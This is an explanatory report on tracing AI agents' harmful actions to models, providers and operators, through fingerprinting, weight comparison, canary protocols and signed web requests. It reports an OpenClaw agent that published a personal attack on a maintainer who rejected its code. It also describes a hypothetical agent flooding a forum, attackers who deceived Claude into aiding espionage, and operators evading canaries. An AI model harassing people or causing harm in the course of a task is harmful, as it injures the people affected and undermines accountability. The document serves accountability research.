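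If Anthropic has described its records accurately, they are good evidence of who was collecting Claude's answers, but they don't show how much of any model's behaviour came from those answers. Outsiders cannot check the records, and Anthropic competes with these companies and has campaigned for limits on China's access to chips. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to hold back Chinese competitors and noted that the whole industry uses distillation. Alibaba had not responded to their request for comment by publication.

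The Chinese opinion piece *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* (Huxiu, 2026) argues that Anthropic uses the phrase "distillation attack" for three different complaints: breaking a contract by training on Claude's outputs, opening fake accounts, and secretly forwarding customers' requests to Claude. The distinction also matters for attribution, because training on Claude's outputs may make another model resemble Claude, while opening a fake account doesn't change how a model behaves.

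A different mistake could occur if a service secretly forwarded prompts to another company's model. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports Anthropic's claim that laboratories sent customers' prompts to Claude and presented the answers as their own. An agent on such a service would behave like Claude because at least some of its requests were handled by Claude. A fingerprint could then correctly identify Claude even when both the service and the operator named the wrong model.

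According to Anthropic, the February campaigns focused on reasoning, coding and tool use, and some of the best agent fingerprints rely on the same abilities. Wang and colleagues found that distillation can affect such fingerprints. DeepSeek had trained several Qwen and Llama models on answers from its R1 model, and the tool choices of these models differed from each other, on average, about a third as much as they differed from those of other model families.

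A small amount of imitation may not be enough to disguise a model. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on a larger one's tool choices in 48 situations. The small model then matched the larger one in those situations, but the test could still tell them apart in 12 new ones.

A model calling itself ChatGPT is poor evidence of distillation, since its training data may just have included online text about ChatGPT. When Claude Sonnet 5 calls itself GPT-5, people don't treat that as proof that Anthropic copied OpenAI.

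### Products that do not name their model

The programming tool company Cursor launched its coding model Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* describes how a developer named Fynn found this out within hours by passing Cursor's traffic through a program on his own computer and reading the model's ID.

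Cursor confirmed that it built Composer 2 on a Kimi model from Moonshot. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor vice-president said that about a quarter of the computing behind the final model went into the original and the rest into Cursor's own training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names the original as Kimi K2.5 and describes two stages of further training, first mainly on code and then on realistic programming tasks. Cursor started from the same Kimi model for Composer 2.5, released in May, and its own later training took 85% of the total computing, according to handyai's *Model Drop* (2026).

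Those percentages don't show where a particular habit came from, because a model can pick up a bad habit in a short period of training and can keep an old one through a long period.

Fynn could read the ID because he was a customer and the traffic started on his own machine. The owner of a website that Composer 2 visited would see only the visit. If they recognised behaviour typical of Kimi, they might reasonably complain to Moonshot, although Moonshot did not do the later training or supply the product.

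### Auditing a service's claim

A customer can check whether a service runs the model it advertises by comparing it with a trusted copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced the best-known method, model equality testing, which collects many answers to the same prompts from both and tests whether they differ by more than chance. In 2025 they reported that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers that differed from those of the trusted copy.

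That doesn't mean all 11 had swapped the model. A service may have compressed it to save money or added its own hidden instructions. *AgentProv* compares tool choices to avoid false alarms caused by hidden instructions.

The test offers a model several tools that would do the same job, such as three for adding an event to a calendar, and records which it picks. It does this 50 times in each of 20 situations, for both the service and the trusted copy, and adds up the squared differences:

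T = sum over all situations and tools of (share in the trusted copy − share in the service)²

To find out how large T could be by chance, a program mixes the two sets of choices, then splits them at random and recalculates T 1,000 times. If the real T is larger than 95% of these values, the test reports a mismatch. The audit takes 1,000 requests from each side and costs well under a dollar.

Wang and colleagues then ran five models with three kinds of hidden instruction, so that any reported mismatch would be a false alarm. Their test gave 1 false alarm in 15 trials, while model equality testing, an older method, gave 10. For 3 of the 5 models, the older method gave a false alarm even when the hidden instruction was a single blank space.

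The two tests also disagreed about nine real services that offer open-weight models through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. Model equality testing reported eight mismatches and *AgentProv* reported two. Outsiders don't know which of the nine had changed the model. Five appeared to add hidden text, and model equality testing flagged all five, so some of its eight mismatches may well be false alarms. Nine OpenAI models sold through OpenRouter all matched OpenAI's own service.

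Some substitutions are much cruder than serving a compressed version of the same model. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 11 of 24 services from unofficial resellers failed an identity check. One reseller charged for GPT-5 but supplied GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

*AgentProv* needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison, and it can miss a service that substitutes another model only some of the time. In two experiments, it detected the substitution when 30% of requests still went to the genuine model, but not when half did. An investigator who relies on a service's records may therefore identify the wrong model, even if the operator has answered honestly.

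### Comparing weights

Investigators who have the weights of two models can check directly whether one was derived from the other. Training from scratch starts with random weights, so separately trained models have unrelated weights even if they give similar answers. Fine-tuning starts with the existing weights and usually changes each of them only slightly.

Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, describe a tool that does this without downloading whole models. It reads about half a million numbers from each of the model's main tables of weights, always at the same positions, and calculates their cosine similarity:

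similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ ÷ √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²)

Here a and b are the numbers from the two models. The result is 1 if they are the same or proportional, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. A compressed copy of one Mistral model scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool combines this result with three other measurements into a probability that one model descends from the other, and does not name a parent if that probability is below 90%.

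Bin Adil and Aamir tested the method on 13 models whose makers had documented their origins, with eight possible parents for each. It identified the right parent every time and made no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs. With only 107 pairs, the true rate of false matches could still be almost 3%.

*Training Leaves Traces* (2026) reports how well a different weight-based score works after common changes to GPT-2, a small model from 2019. A score near 1 indicates that one model descends from another.

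| Change to the original | *Training Leaves Traces*, average score | Bin Adil and Aamir |
|---|---|---|
| Compression (fewer digits per number) | 0.999 | Matched in one format, undecided in another |
| Fine-tuning | 0.980 after one pass through the data | Right parent |
| Removing 30–70% of the weights | 0.937 | |
| Merging several models | | Proportions recovered to within 0.011 in one case |
| Adding layers | | No match |

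Merging matters because the resulting model has several parents. Most methods blend the parents' weights in fixed proportions, so each number in the merged model is roughly a weighted average:

merged ≈ α₁ × parent₁ + α₂ × parent₂ + …, where the α's add up to 1

The tool finds the proportions of the parent models that best fit the merged model. For a model called Monarch-7B, whose maker had published proportions of 36%, 34% and 30%, it found 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. But it did not certify the model as a merge, partly because two of the parents were almost identical. An investigator also has to supply a list of possible parents, and if the real ones are missing, the calculation will assign shares to more distant ancestors.

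Weight comparison cannot detect distillation, because a model trained on Claude's answers contains none of Claude's weights. A finding that the model's weights were not derived from Claude's would be correct, but it would not rule out distillation.

A similarity score also means little without scores for unrelated models. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between measurements of Huawei's Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied copying Alibaba's model. Bin Adil and Aamir recall that people argued about the figure for days before somebody showed that unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. The group's analysis later disappeared from the internet, and no neutral party could repeat it.

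### Comparing answers

Investigators rarely have the weights of the model behind an agent. If they can still query the model, they can check whether it repeats the original model's mistakes. Unrelated models often give the same right answers, but they are less likely to make the same unusual errors.

Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, turn this into a test of 40 multiple-choice questions. They start with 3,000 questions from a public exam and keep those on which the original model:

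- picks the same wrong answer in most orderings of the options
- clearly prefers it to the alternatives
- disagrees with an unrelated model, which seldom picks that answer

The suspect model answers the best 40 questions in four different orders, and the score is the share of the 160 answers that match the original's. In one example, a fine-tuned version of Qwen-2.5-7B agreed with the original on 39 of 40 questions, while an unrelated model agreed on 10, as expected from guessing among four options. With randomly chosen questions, the gap was narrower, at 32 against 21.

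Zhang and colleagues tested 770 pairs of models, including fine-tuned, merged and compressed versions. With a threshold that wrongly matched 1% of unrelated pairs, *Stemma* detected 87.8% of related ones, while the best of four older methods detected 19%. Much of that gap arose because the original models received questions as plain text, while many of the suspect models received them in a chat format. When every model received plain text, the best older method detected 82% and *Stemma* detected 90%.

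The test also worked despite changes in how an operator runs a model. It detected 93.5% of related pairs, again with 1% false matches, when the suspect models had different instructions, role-play prompts or access to search results.

In the main experiment, a related model is about 88 times as likely to match as an unrelated one. If an investigator starts with 50 equally likely original models, a match with one of them raises its probability from 2% to about 64%. Zhang and colleagues warn against basing an accusation on *Stemma* alone.

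The distilled models in this experiment don't show whether *Stemma* would mistake an imitation of Claude for Claude. One was a Mistral model trained on answers from a DeepSeek model. The researchers counted it as a relative of Mistral because it had Mistral's weights, and they did not measure whether it had also picked up the DeepSeek model's mistakes.

Ines could not question the agent after it left, but if she suspected a particular product, she could subscribe to it and ask it the 40 questions herself.

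### Which model came first?

Similarity between two related models is symmetric, so it can't show which one is the original. Knowing which is the original matters for responsibility, because a flaw can pass from an original to its descendants but not back. The public record often doesn't show this either. Bin Adil and Aamir cite an estimate that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face name no parent.

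Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, use the traces that each round of training leaves behind. Training on a set of examples makes a model assign higher probability to them, and models made from it later tend to keep that gain. For each kind of training, their method calculates:

gain = average of (log-probability of an example in the suspected child − log-probability in the suspected parent)

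Suppose somebody trains model A on legal questions to make B, and then trains B on medical questions to make C. C has gained on both subjects compared with A, but only on medicine compared with B, so B is the better candidate for its parent. B does worse than C on medicine, which suggests that C is not the parent of B. The method chooses the family tree that best fits all the gains together.

When the researchers had the actual training examples, they found the right parent for 74% of models, compared with about 17% for guessing in a family of seven. They also needed the probabilities each model gives to its words, a list of the kinds of training involved, and every model in the family. An investigator with one suspicious agent would seldom have all of these.

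### Marks built into the weights

Before releasing a model, a developer can also mark it by training it to give a particular reply to a secret phrase. If a suspect model gives the same reply to that phrase, it probably comes from the marked one. This doesn't work for models that were released without a mark, and a mark identifies only who released the original, not who fine-tuned or ran the copy.

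A secret reply trained into a model's weights as a mark might help show whether another model was built from those weights or distilled from the first model's answers. A model built from the weights may still give the secret reply, but the ordinary answers used for distillation would probably not contain it.

Further training can weaken a mark. How often the mark survives depends on how the developer made it and how much training follows, so a survival rate from one experiment can't be applied to every fine-tuned model. Deliberate attacks are harder to withstand than ordinary fine-tuning. Bin Adil and Aamir cite 2025 work by Nasery and colleagues in which such attacks defeated fingerprints that researchers had believed to be robust.

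Because fine-tuning can remove a developer's mark from a model, finding the mark is more informative than not finding it. Suppose a developer finds its mark in 60 of 100 fine-tuned copies and in none of 1,000 unrelated models. Finding the mark in a suspect model would then be strong evidence of descent. Its absence would be only 2.5 times as likely in an unrelated model as in a descendant, because 40% of the fine-tuned copies lost the mark.

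### Did the original model or the fine-tuning cause the harm?

Even if a lineage test showed that the shop's agent ran a descendant of the laboratory's model, Ines would not know whether the laboratory or the company that added the sales conversations had taught it to flood a forum. The best way to find out is to run the laboratory's model and its descendant on the same task.

An investigator could build an offline copy of the forum, give each model the employee's sentence 100 times, and count how often each one brings the server down. Both models would need the same scaffold, tools and standing instructions. The investigator should also use the exact weights, because a hosting provider's version may behave differently.

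A third model would make the result easier to interpret: the original, trained for the same length of time on harmless conversations that have nothing to do with sales. It would show whether the sales conversations were the problem or whether almost any further training would have had the same effect. These are some results the investigator might get:

| Floods in 100 runs: original | Fine-tuned on sales | Fine-tuned on harmless text | Likely source |
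|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 60 | 57 | The original model |
| 2 | 60 | 3 | The sales conversations |
| 2 | 60 | 55 | Further training of almost any kind |

In the first case, the fine-tuner didn't create the habit but could have found it by testing. In the second, the fine-tuner is the obvious party to blame. The third is harder to judge because the laboratory had trained the model to hold back but published it in a form that easily lost this restraint, and the fine-tuner never checked whether the model still had it.

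A small difference between the models could easily be due to chance. If the original flooded the forum in 5 runs and the fine-tuned model in 12, the investigator would need several hundred more runs to tell whether the difference was real. If neither model caused a flood in a different scaffold, the shop's scaffold was part of the cause, whichever model flooded the forum more often.

The comparison can also be biased against the original model. Cursor trained Composer 2 in the same scaffold that its customers use, so Kimi K2.5 might make mistakes there only because it wasn't trained with those tools. Testing the models in scaffolds equally familiar to each would help distinguish such mistakes from a harmful tendency.

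Cursor's report describes habits that appeared during later training. While practising programming tasks, the model began to write long stretches of reasoning into code comments, or to ignore every tool except the command line. Cursor changed the rewards to discourage this. If it hadn't, customers might have blamed Kimi for habits that developed in Cursor's training.

Other descendants of the same original model can serve as a further check. If several companies have fine-tuned it on different material and all their models flood the forum, the behavior probably came from the original. Ogawa and colleagues cite evidence that descendants inherit some weaknesses: prompts designed to trick an original model work better on its descendants than prompts designed for unrelated models do.

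The fine-tuner may refuse to share its weights, but Ines could still do part of the comparison with the published original model. If that model floods her test forum in more than half of its runs, the sales conversations weren't needed to cause the problem. If it never does, she should look next at the fine-tuning and the scaffold.

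## Can an action be traced to the account or person behind the agent?

Even a perfect fingerprint identifies only a model, which thousands of customers may be using. To stop a particular agent or hold someone responsible for it, an investigator needs to identify the account billed for the model or the person who started the agent. In February 2026, the engineer Scott Shambaugh tried, as an outsider, to find the person behind an agent.

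In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) describes an agent "of unknown ownership", named "MJ Rathbun", that submitted a code change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the library, turned the change down because the project requires a human who understands any new code. The agent responded by publishing a 1,100-word attack on his character.

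### What Shambaugh could find out

The scaffold was easy to identify because the agent presented itself as an OpenClaw agent. OpenClaw lets people give an agent a personality and run it on their own computers. In his second post, Shambaugh wrote that nobody had claimed the agent and asked for help analysing its activity on GitHub, the site where programmers share code.

A reader, Robert Lehmann, showed how to extract the record of the agent's activity. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published its attack eight hours in. Hardly any person could keep that up, so a program was almost certainly running. But somebody could have sent it an instruction in the eighth hour and then left it to run.

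Shambaugh also plotted the agent's activity by time of day, which might have hinted at the operator's time zone. But the agent was often replying to other people, so he thought the plot mostly reflected when American users were active. The agent's own comments didn't identify the operator either. It wrote that its operator had told it to stop arguing with maintainers, but it named the operator as "MJ (crabby-rathbun)", which was its own GitHub account.

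No outsider established which model wrote the attack. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* lists both the model and the deployer as unknown. It lists OpenClaw and Moltbook, a social network for agents, as the alleged developers. Both names were publicly visible.

### An anonymous confession

Shambaugh asked everyone with an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs. He asked the operator to prove it by sending him a unique key and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would rule out hoaxers without access to those accounts, without requiring the real operator to give a name.

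The operator came forward six days after the attack but remained anonymous. According to Shambaugh, the operator posted an account of events on the agent's blog, so they evidently controlled the blog. They called the agent a social experiment and said it ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. They had switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

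The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent told them about comments on its work, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

Control of the blog is good evidence that this person ran the agent, but it doesn't verify the rest of their story. The operator also published the agent's "soul" document, a file of standing instructions that included "Don't stand down". The agent had posted a matching copy, but the operator also controlled the account it posted from, so that copy adds little corroboration.

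Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without being told to, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. One of his clues was that the operator's post had curly apostrophes while the agent's posts had straight ones, which suggests that the operator typed theirs in a word processor. This difference would be easy to fake, though few people would think to do it.

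The operator supplied nearly everything the public knows about them. Shambaugh found a few clues to the operator's location and demographic, but he kept them private because he did not want a witch hunt. The agent's GitHub account became inactive, and he asked GitHub to preserve the account as a public record.

### Planting a signal for the provider to find

The companies that served the models were better placed to find the operator. Each would normally have logged its share of the agent's model calls under a customer account, but had no reason to connect those calls with a quarrel on GitHub. Chocron and colleagues propose a protocol for connecting them using canaries, which a hosting provider can later find in its logs.

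An authority acts for the victim. It might be a police force, a platform's abuse team or another accountable organisation that hosting providers have agreed to deal with. The protocol has four steps:

1. The authority puts a canary into something it expects the agent to read.
2. It notes when the agent read it, and sends hosting providers the canary and a narrow time window around that moment.
3. Each provider searches the model inputs of every session that was active in the window.
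4. The provider reviews the accounts behind any matches. It can warn or suspend them, or pass the result to the authority for legal process.

The authority doesn't need to know which provider served the model, because it can ask all the participating ones. The work is manageable because each provider searches only the sessions active during the narrow time window, not its whole log.

MJ Rathbun would have been a good candidate for tracing with an invented reference number. Its operator had told it to set up regular reminders to check GitHub for mentions, so a reply containing such a number would probably have reached a model before long. Switching between providers would not have prevented the tracing, because whichever provider processed the reply would have had the number in its log beside a customer's account.

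A reference number is one kind of lexical canary, which is an exact string of characters. In tests with no attempt at evasion, Chocron and colleagues recovered every reference code they put into a conversation and every random ID they planted in a server's response.

Such a string is useful only if it reaches the model intact. Speech recognition may transcribe it incorrectly, or the scaffold may omit it when summarising a page. When another model first extracted the content of each web page, the eight most durable of 30 canary strings still got through more than 60% of the time.

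If the agent answers messages or phone calls, the authority can deliver the canary by contacting it. Otherwise the authority has to predict where the agent will go next, which is fairly easy if, for example, the agent is writing to a company's employees one after another. If the authority guesses wrong, the agent never reads the canary and the search fails, but this doesn't implicate anyone else.

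### Canaries made of meaning

A malicious operator can alter incoming text before the model receives it, which may destroy a canary that relies on an exact string. For these cases, Chocron and colleagues use semantic canaries, which are features of the content's meaning, style or structure. These might be a phone caller's mood and way of framing a request, or a web page's purpose and layout.

A single feature, such as an angry caller, is not enough to identify anyone, because many sessions share it at any moment. The authority therefore draws five features at random from a list of, say, 30, which allows 142,506 possible sets, and keeps the draw secret. A language model then works the chosen features into the authority's messages without changing their topic.

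The provider receives the secret set and runs a classifier that estimates which of the five features each session contains. It reports a match if it finds at least a chosen number of them, such as three.

The researchers build the list by having a language model suggest features that the agent would have to understand to do its job. They then check how often each feature appears in 500 ordinary items and discard the very rare and very common ones, because a rare feature might reveal the trap and a common one would hardly narrow the search.

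Because the draw is secret, the protection should hold even if the operator knows the full list. An operator who refused everything that could produce a match would also lose a lot of ordinary material. At settings that kept the provider's false matches below 2%, the loss was 84% of conversations, 46% of web pages and 43% of hacking sessions.

### Three tests

Chocron and colleagues tested semantic canaries in three settings. For communication, they generated 200,000 conversations about everyday problems. For the web, they added canaries to 10,000 real pages and compared them with about 200,000 unmarked ones. For cyberattacks, they added canaries to the pages of 15 hacking exercises and built an agent that tried to solve the exercises.

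The table gives results with five canaries per session. The last two columns show how many marked sessions the provider still found when the operator's software reworded everything, and when the operator knew the full list of features and targeted them.

| Setting | Needed for a match | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched | Found after rewording | Found against an informed operator |
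|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 83.1% | 19.2% |
| Web | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Cyber | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 92.9% | 71.4% |

Web pages held up best because they repeat their purpose in menus, headings and text. Conversations held up much less well, but with nine canaries the provider still found 84.7% of marked conversations after an informed operator had altered the messages. Those changes also removed more than a quarter of the messages' names and numbers, which an agent might need.

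In the cyber test, the canaries seem to have hindered the agent. It solved 46% of the exercises with no canaries, 39% with six and 31% with seven. A victim may welcome that effect, but canaries may also change the behavior an investigator is trying to document.

These figures may somewhat overstate the protocol's accuracy. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, so the classifier had more text in which to find the features. The researchers measured the false match rate in the cyber test on only 150 sessions, so a single error changes it by 0.7 percentage points. They also did not test the protocol on a real provider's logs, which would contain far more varied sessions.

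### False matches in a large log

Combining canaries helps a great deal if they are rare and independent. Suppose a million sessions are active in the window, and each canary appears by chance in 1 session in 1,000. A search for one canary would produce about 1,000 false matches. A search for three would produce almost none:

1,000,000 × (1/1,000)³ = 0.001

The measured rates are far worse than that. At the settings in the table, a million unmarked sessions would produce about 15,000 false matches for conversations, or 106,000 for web pages. A stricter rule for conversations, requiring six canaries out of nine, reduced the false match rate to 0.20% and found 79% of marked conversations. It would still produce 2,000 false matches in a million. If only one agent had read the canaries, any given match would have about a 1 in 2,500 chance of being right.

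The features are also far from independent, and sessions that contain some of them evidently tend to contain many. In the cyber test, the classifier detected an average of 6.3 of 28 features in an unmarked session. If every feature were equally common and independent, all seven in a secret set would appear together in about 0.003% of sessions. The measured rate was 1.8%, which is far higher even allowing for the small sample.

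A semantic search is therefore best for producing a shortlist. If only 1,000 sessions were active in the window, the strict rule would give about two false matches, which a person could review. The authority could also plant a new set the next day. If each unrelated account had an independent 0.2% chance of matching each time, about four in a million would match both times.

Lexical canaries largely avoid this problem, because a long random string almost never turns up by accident. But an exact match proves only that the model read the canary during that session. If another gardener had asked a chatbot to summarise the same page of Ines's forum that Friday night, the string would be in that session too. Before suspending anyone, the provider would need to check which session also produced the nine hundred posts.

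### When the agent has gone

The protocol, as described, works on an agent that is still active. MJ Rathbun kept running for six days, but the shop's agent had left by the time Ines woke up, and the agents on DSE wiki had been silent for two months when the researchers published their report.

Some of these cases could still be traceable. Chocron and colleagues use as a lexical canary any passage the agent read that is long enough and unique within the window. So Ines could supply a distinctive sentence from a member's post and the time her server delivered it.

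An agent's own writing might work even better, since the provider's log is supposed to include the model's output. If the text of the attack on Shambaugh appeared in a model's output before anyone had published it, that session would almost certainly be the source. A match from after publication would be weaker evidence, because people, including Shambaugh himself, asked chatbots about the attack, which would have put its contents into unrelated sessions.

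All of this depends on how long providers keep their logs. For semantic canaries, Chocron and colleagues propose keeping the material that the classifier needs for only a short time, so an investigator who arrives months later may at most be able to search for exact text.

A search can also fail because the right provider did not take part or protected its customer, so an empty result is weak evidence that an account was not involved. A search cannot reach a model running on the operator's own machines. Shambaugh similarly pointed out that the major laboratories' safeguards do nothing about open-source models on personal computers.

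Chocron and colleagues exclude self-hosted models from their protocol, though it covers open-weight models served by a hosting provider. They argue that most capable agents, including malicious ones, use hosted models because these are convenient and powerful. But as the models people can run at home improve, operators who want to avoid being traced have less reason to use a hosted one.

### An account that belongs to someone else

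Tracing an agent's action to the right account may still identify the wrong person. *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences*, a workshop summary from the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that current login and logging practices assume an identifiable human behind each action. When an agent acts, the account holder may not know what it is doing or may not be its operator.

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes criminals who stole companies' API keys, the codes that let software use a model and charge an account for it. They used one key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. A canary in one of those attacks would have led to the company that owned the key. The provider could have cancelled the key, but it would have needed other evidence to identify the attackers.

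Resellers create a similar gap. If a customer buys access through a marketplace, the company running the model may see only the marketplace's account, and the authority would have to ask the marketplace to search its records.

### The power to search conversations

Unlike a requirement that every agent carry a signed identifier, the protocol does not make ordinary operators identify themselves to each site they visit, which is a clear advantage for privacy. However, it gives authorities a way to find out who showed a particular text to a model.

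A ministry looking for the source of a leak could take a paragraph from the leaked document, call it a canary, and ask providers which accounts had it in a conversation on a particular day. The request would look much like one for a rogue agent, but the matching account might belong to a journalist who had asked a chatbot to explain the paragraph. Semantic searches could also pick out people who hold a particular opinion, by combining topic and tone.

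Chocron and colleagues propose several safeguards. Providers would accept requests only from authenticated authorities with a legitimate basis, limit how many they could make, and keep records for audit. The search would take place inside the provider, so the authority would not see unrelated conversations. Staff would review matches before acting on them, and the provider would set the matching threshold according to the harm a false match could do.

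These safeguards depend heavily on the provider's willingness to refuse. The provider can't tell from a string of text whether the authority planted it or copied it from somewhere, so it should also ask for evidence of the incident and of where and when the agent read the canary. The protocol keeps each request secret from the operator, which makes sense during an investigation. But an innocent customer whose account matched might never learn of the search and so couldn't challenge it.

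The threshold matters more as the consequences become more serious. A false match rate of 1.5% might be acceptable if a match leads an employee to look at a session. It would be indefensible if matches were used to suspend accounts automatically or hand over customers' names.

### From accounts to named groups

Providers already investigate their own customers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the company noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, it banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. The attackers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty targets and broken into a few.

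Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group, but its announcement does not give the evidence for this. Anthropic had good records of what the accounts did with Claude, but acknowledged that it could see only their use of Claude. The attackers also lied about who they were, telling Claude that it worked for a legitimate cybersecurity firm.

The September 2026 report gives more detail on how Anthropic connects accounts to names. Anthropic gives each set of related activity its own label, beginning with GTG for "Generative Threat Group", and can do this without knowing who the people are. It then compares the activity with what others have published about known groups.

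The clues to who was behind GTG-20006 included the operator's use of Russian, the handle "JackPoterz", and attacks on the Ukrainian government and drone makers. Anthropic calls its attribution "consistent with" public reporting that links this actor to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian state hacking group. This is a much weaker claim than "high confidence", because other Russian-speaking spies might have chosen similar targets and methods.

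The link in the second case, GTG-50014, is even weaker. Anthropic suspects that several clusters of criminals were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. Although the clusters had different tools and ways of working, Anthropic treats them as one operation because their approaches and aims were similar. Unrelated criminals who copy a successful method might also share these similarities.

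One French-speaking member left better evidence. They used three aliases, exposed their own server's IP address, and registered a web domain that imitated the French national police. Police could ask the server company and the domain registrar who had paid, which might lead to a person even if the Claude account was in a false name.

Outsiders can check parts of these reports. Anthropic published malware names, aliases and a web address, which other companies can compare with their own records. Microsoft had described one of GTG-20006's methods, an attack on hotel Wi-Fi, two months earlier. Other companies' records and reports can confirm that an attack took place and may connect it with a known group, but only Anthropic's records show which Claude accounts took part.

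The reports also don't show how often such attributions are right. Anthropic chose these cases as its most notable and novel, and readers can't tell how many other investigations ended with an account banned but its user unidentified.

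## Should agents carry identifiers that websites can check?

Searching a provider's logs takes time and the provider's cooperation. If the agent's requests had carried a name that Ines could check, she might have had an answer on Saturday morning. Agents can already identify themselves to websites with a line of text, a published list of addresses or a digital signature.

The line of text is the user-agent string, where a browser or bot gives its name and version. It is the weakest of the three, because any program can send any text. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, describe it as a requested standard that nobody can enforce. Even an honest agent may call itself Chrome, because some pages don't display properly otherwise.

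Published address ranges are harder to fake, so visits from OpenAI's listed addresses were useful evidence in the wiki case. But many agent companies rent their servers. Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that the cloud company publishes those servers' addresses as its own, so little ties them to the agent company. Buying a separate block of addresses is expensive, and they may have a bad reputation from a previous owner.

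Meunier and Major's proposal, known as Web Bot Auth, relies on signatures instead. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a general method for signing web requests that became a standard in February 2024.

### One signed request

In August 2025, Willison asked ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's browsing agent, to open a test page on his website, and recorded what arrived. Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT agent’s user-agent*, writes that the agent at first seemed to be hiding its identity, because its user-agent string was that of Chrome on a Mac. But the request also had three less familiar parts:

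- a name, "https://chatgpt.com"
- a list of what the signature covered, with a creation time, an expiry time one hour later, a one-time code and the fingerprint of a key
- the signature itself

The signature covered the website's domain, the type of request, the path of the page and the name "https://chatgpt.com". OpenAI keeps the private key that makes such signatures and publishes a matching public key for checking them. To verify the request, a website:

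1. fetches the public keys from a fixed address on chatgpt.com, or uses a recent copy
2. picks the key whose fingerprint matches the one in the request
3. rebuilds the signed text from the request it received
4. checks the signature against that text and makes sure it has not expired

The mathematics of the last step explains why the website can check a signature but can't forge one. ChatGPT agent used a method called Ed25519. The private key is a very large secret number, a, and the public key is

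A = a × B

where B is a fixed point on a curve that everyone uses. The multiplication is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from A to a. To sign a text, OpenAI's software takes a new secret number r, calculates R = r × B, and turns R, A and the text into a number h. It then sends R together with s = r + h × a. The website calculates h for itself and checks that

s × B = R + h × A

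Both sides equal r × B + h × a × B, so the check succeeds if the signer knew a. If somebody had changed the page's path in transit, the website would compute a different h and the check would fail.

Ines could therefore show a signed request to a court or to OpenAI, and nobody could reasonably suspect her of inventing it. She would also need to keep a copy of the public key, because companies replace their keys and remove the old ones.

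### What the signature proves

Willison called this a "rock-solid way" to identify traffic from ChatGPT agent. Meunier and Major describe a valid signature more narrowly, as proof that somebody holding a key published at that web address signed the covered parts of the request. It does not show that the agent is harmless or that anyone authorised what it did.

When an agent posts a message, the signature may not cover the most important part, which is the text. The text travels in the body of the request, and the signature covers the body only if the agent adds a digest (a short code calculated from the body). The draft leaves this optional because most automated traffic only reads pages. A signature like the one Willison recorded would show that ChatGPT agent had posted something to Ines's forum, but not what it had written.

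Someone who intercepted the request could also resend it to the same page until it expired. The website can prevent this by remembering each one-time code and rejecting repeats.

The signature contains the company's name, which would be the same for every customer, so it doesn't identify the person or business that set the task. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists OpenAI as the operator but describes the access as "intermediary", which means end users can control the agent. Meunier and Major deliberately leave out any way of verifying human users and warn that a key tied to one person could be used to track that person.

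The signature doesn't identify the model either. OpenAI trained the model behind ChatGPT agent and also sends the agent's requests, but the garden-supply shop's agent ran on software from another firm. If the requests left from that firm's servers, the firm would sign them, and the signature would identify neither the laboratory nor the fine-tuner. Ines would still be much better off, because she would know which company held the shop's account and could give that company the exact time of each request.

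### How agents appear to websites now

Only 7 of the 30 products in the 2025 AI Agent Index publish both of the older signals, identifying text and IP address ranges.

Methods of identifying agents to people can also have gaps. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT* entry lists data attached to images and a watermark for synthetic voices, neither of which would help someone who received a written message.

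Seiden and colleagues built 20 websites that showed each visitor different made-up facts, then asked 18 chatbots about the sites. If a chatbot repeated a fact that only one visitor had seen, that visitor had probably supplied it. Many chatbots used visitors that looked like ordinary browsers, and some kept changing their user-agent strings.

Chatbots also often repeated facts that only search engines' crawlers had seen. Even if those crawlers had signed every request honestly, the website would not have known which chatbot received the page. The study covers chatbots looking up information, so it doesn't show how agents appear to websites when they post messages or buy things.

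Companies often can't tell their own agents apart. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations gave agents identities of their own. Another 45.6% ran them on shared API keys, so a log entry might not show which agent had acted.

### An identifier for each run

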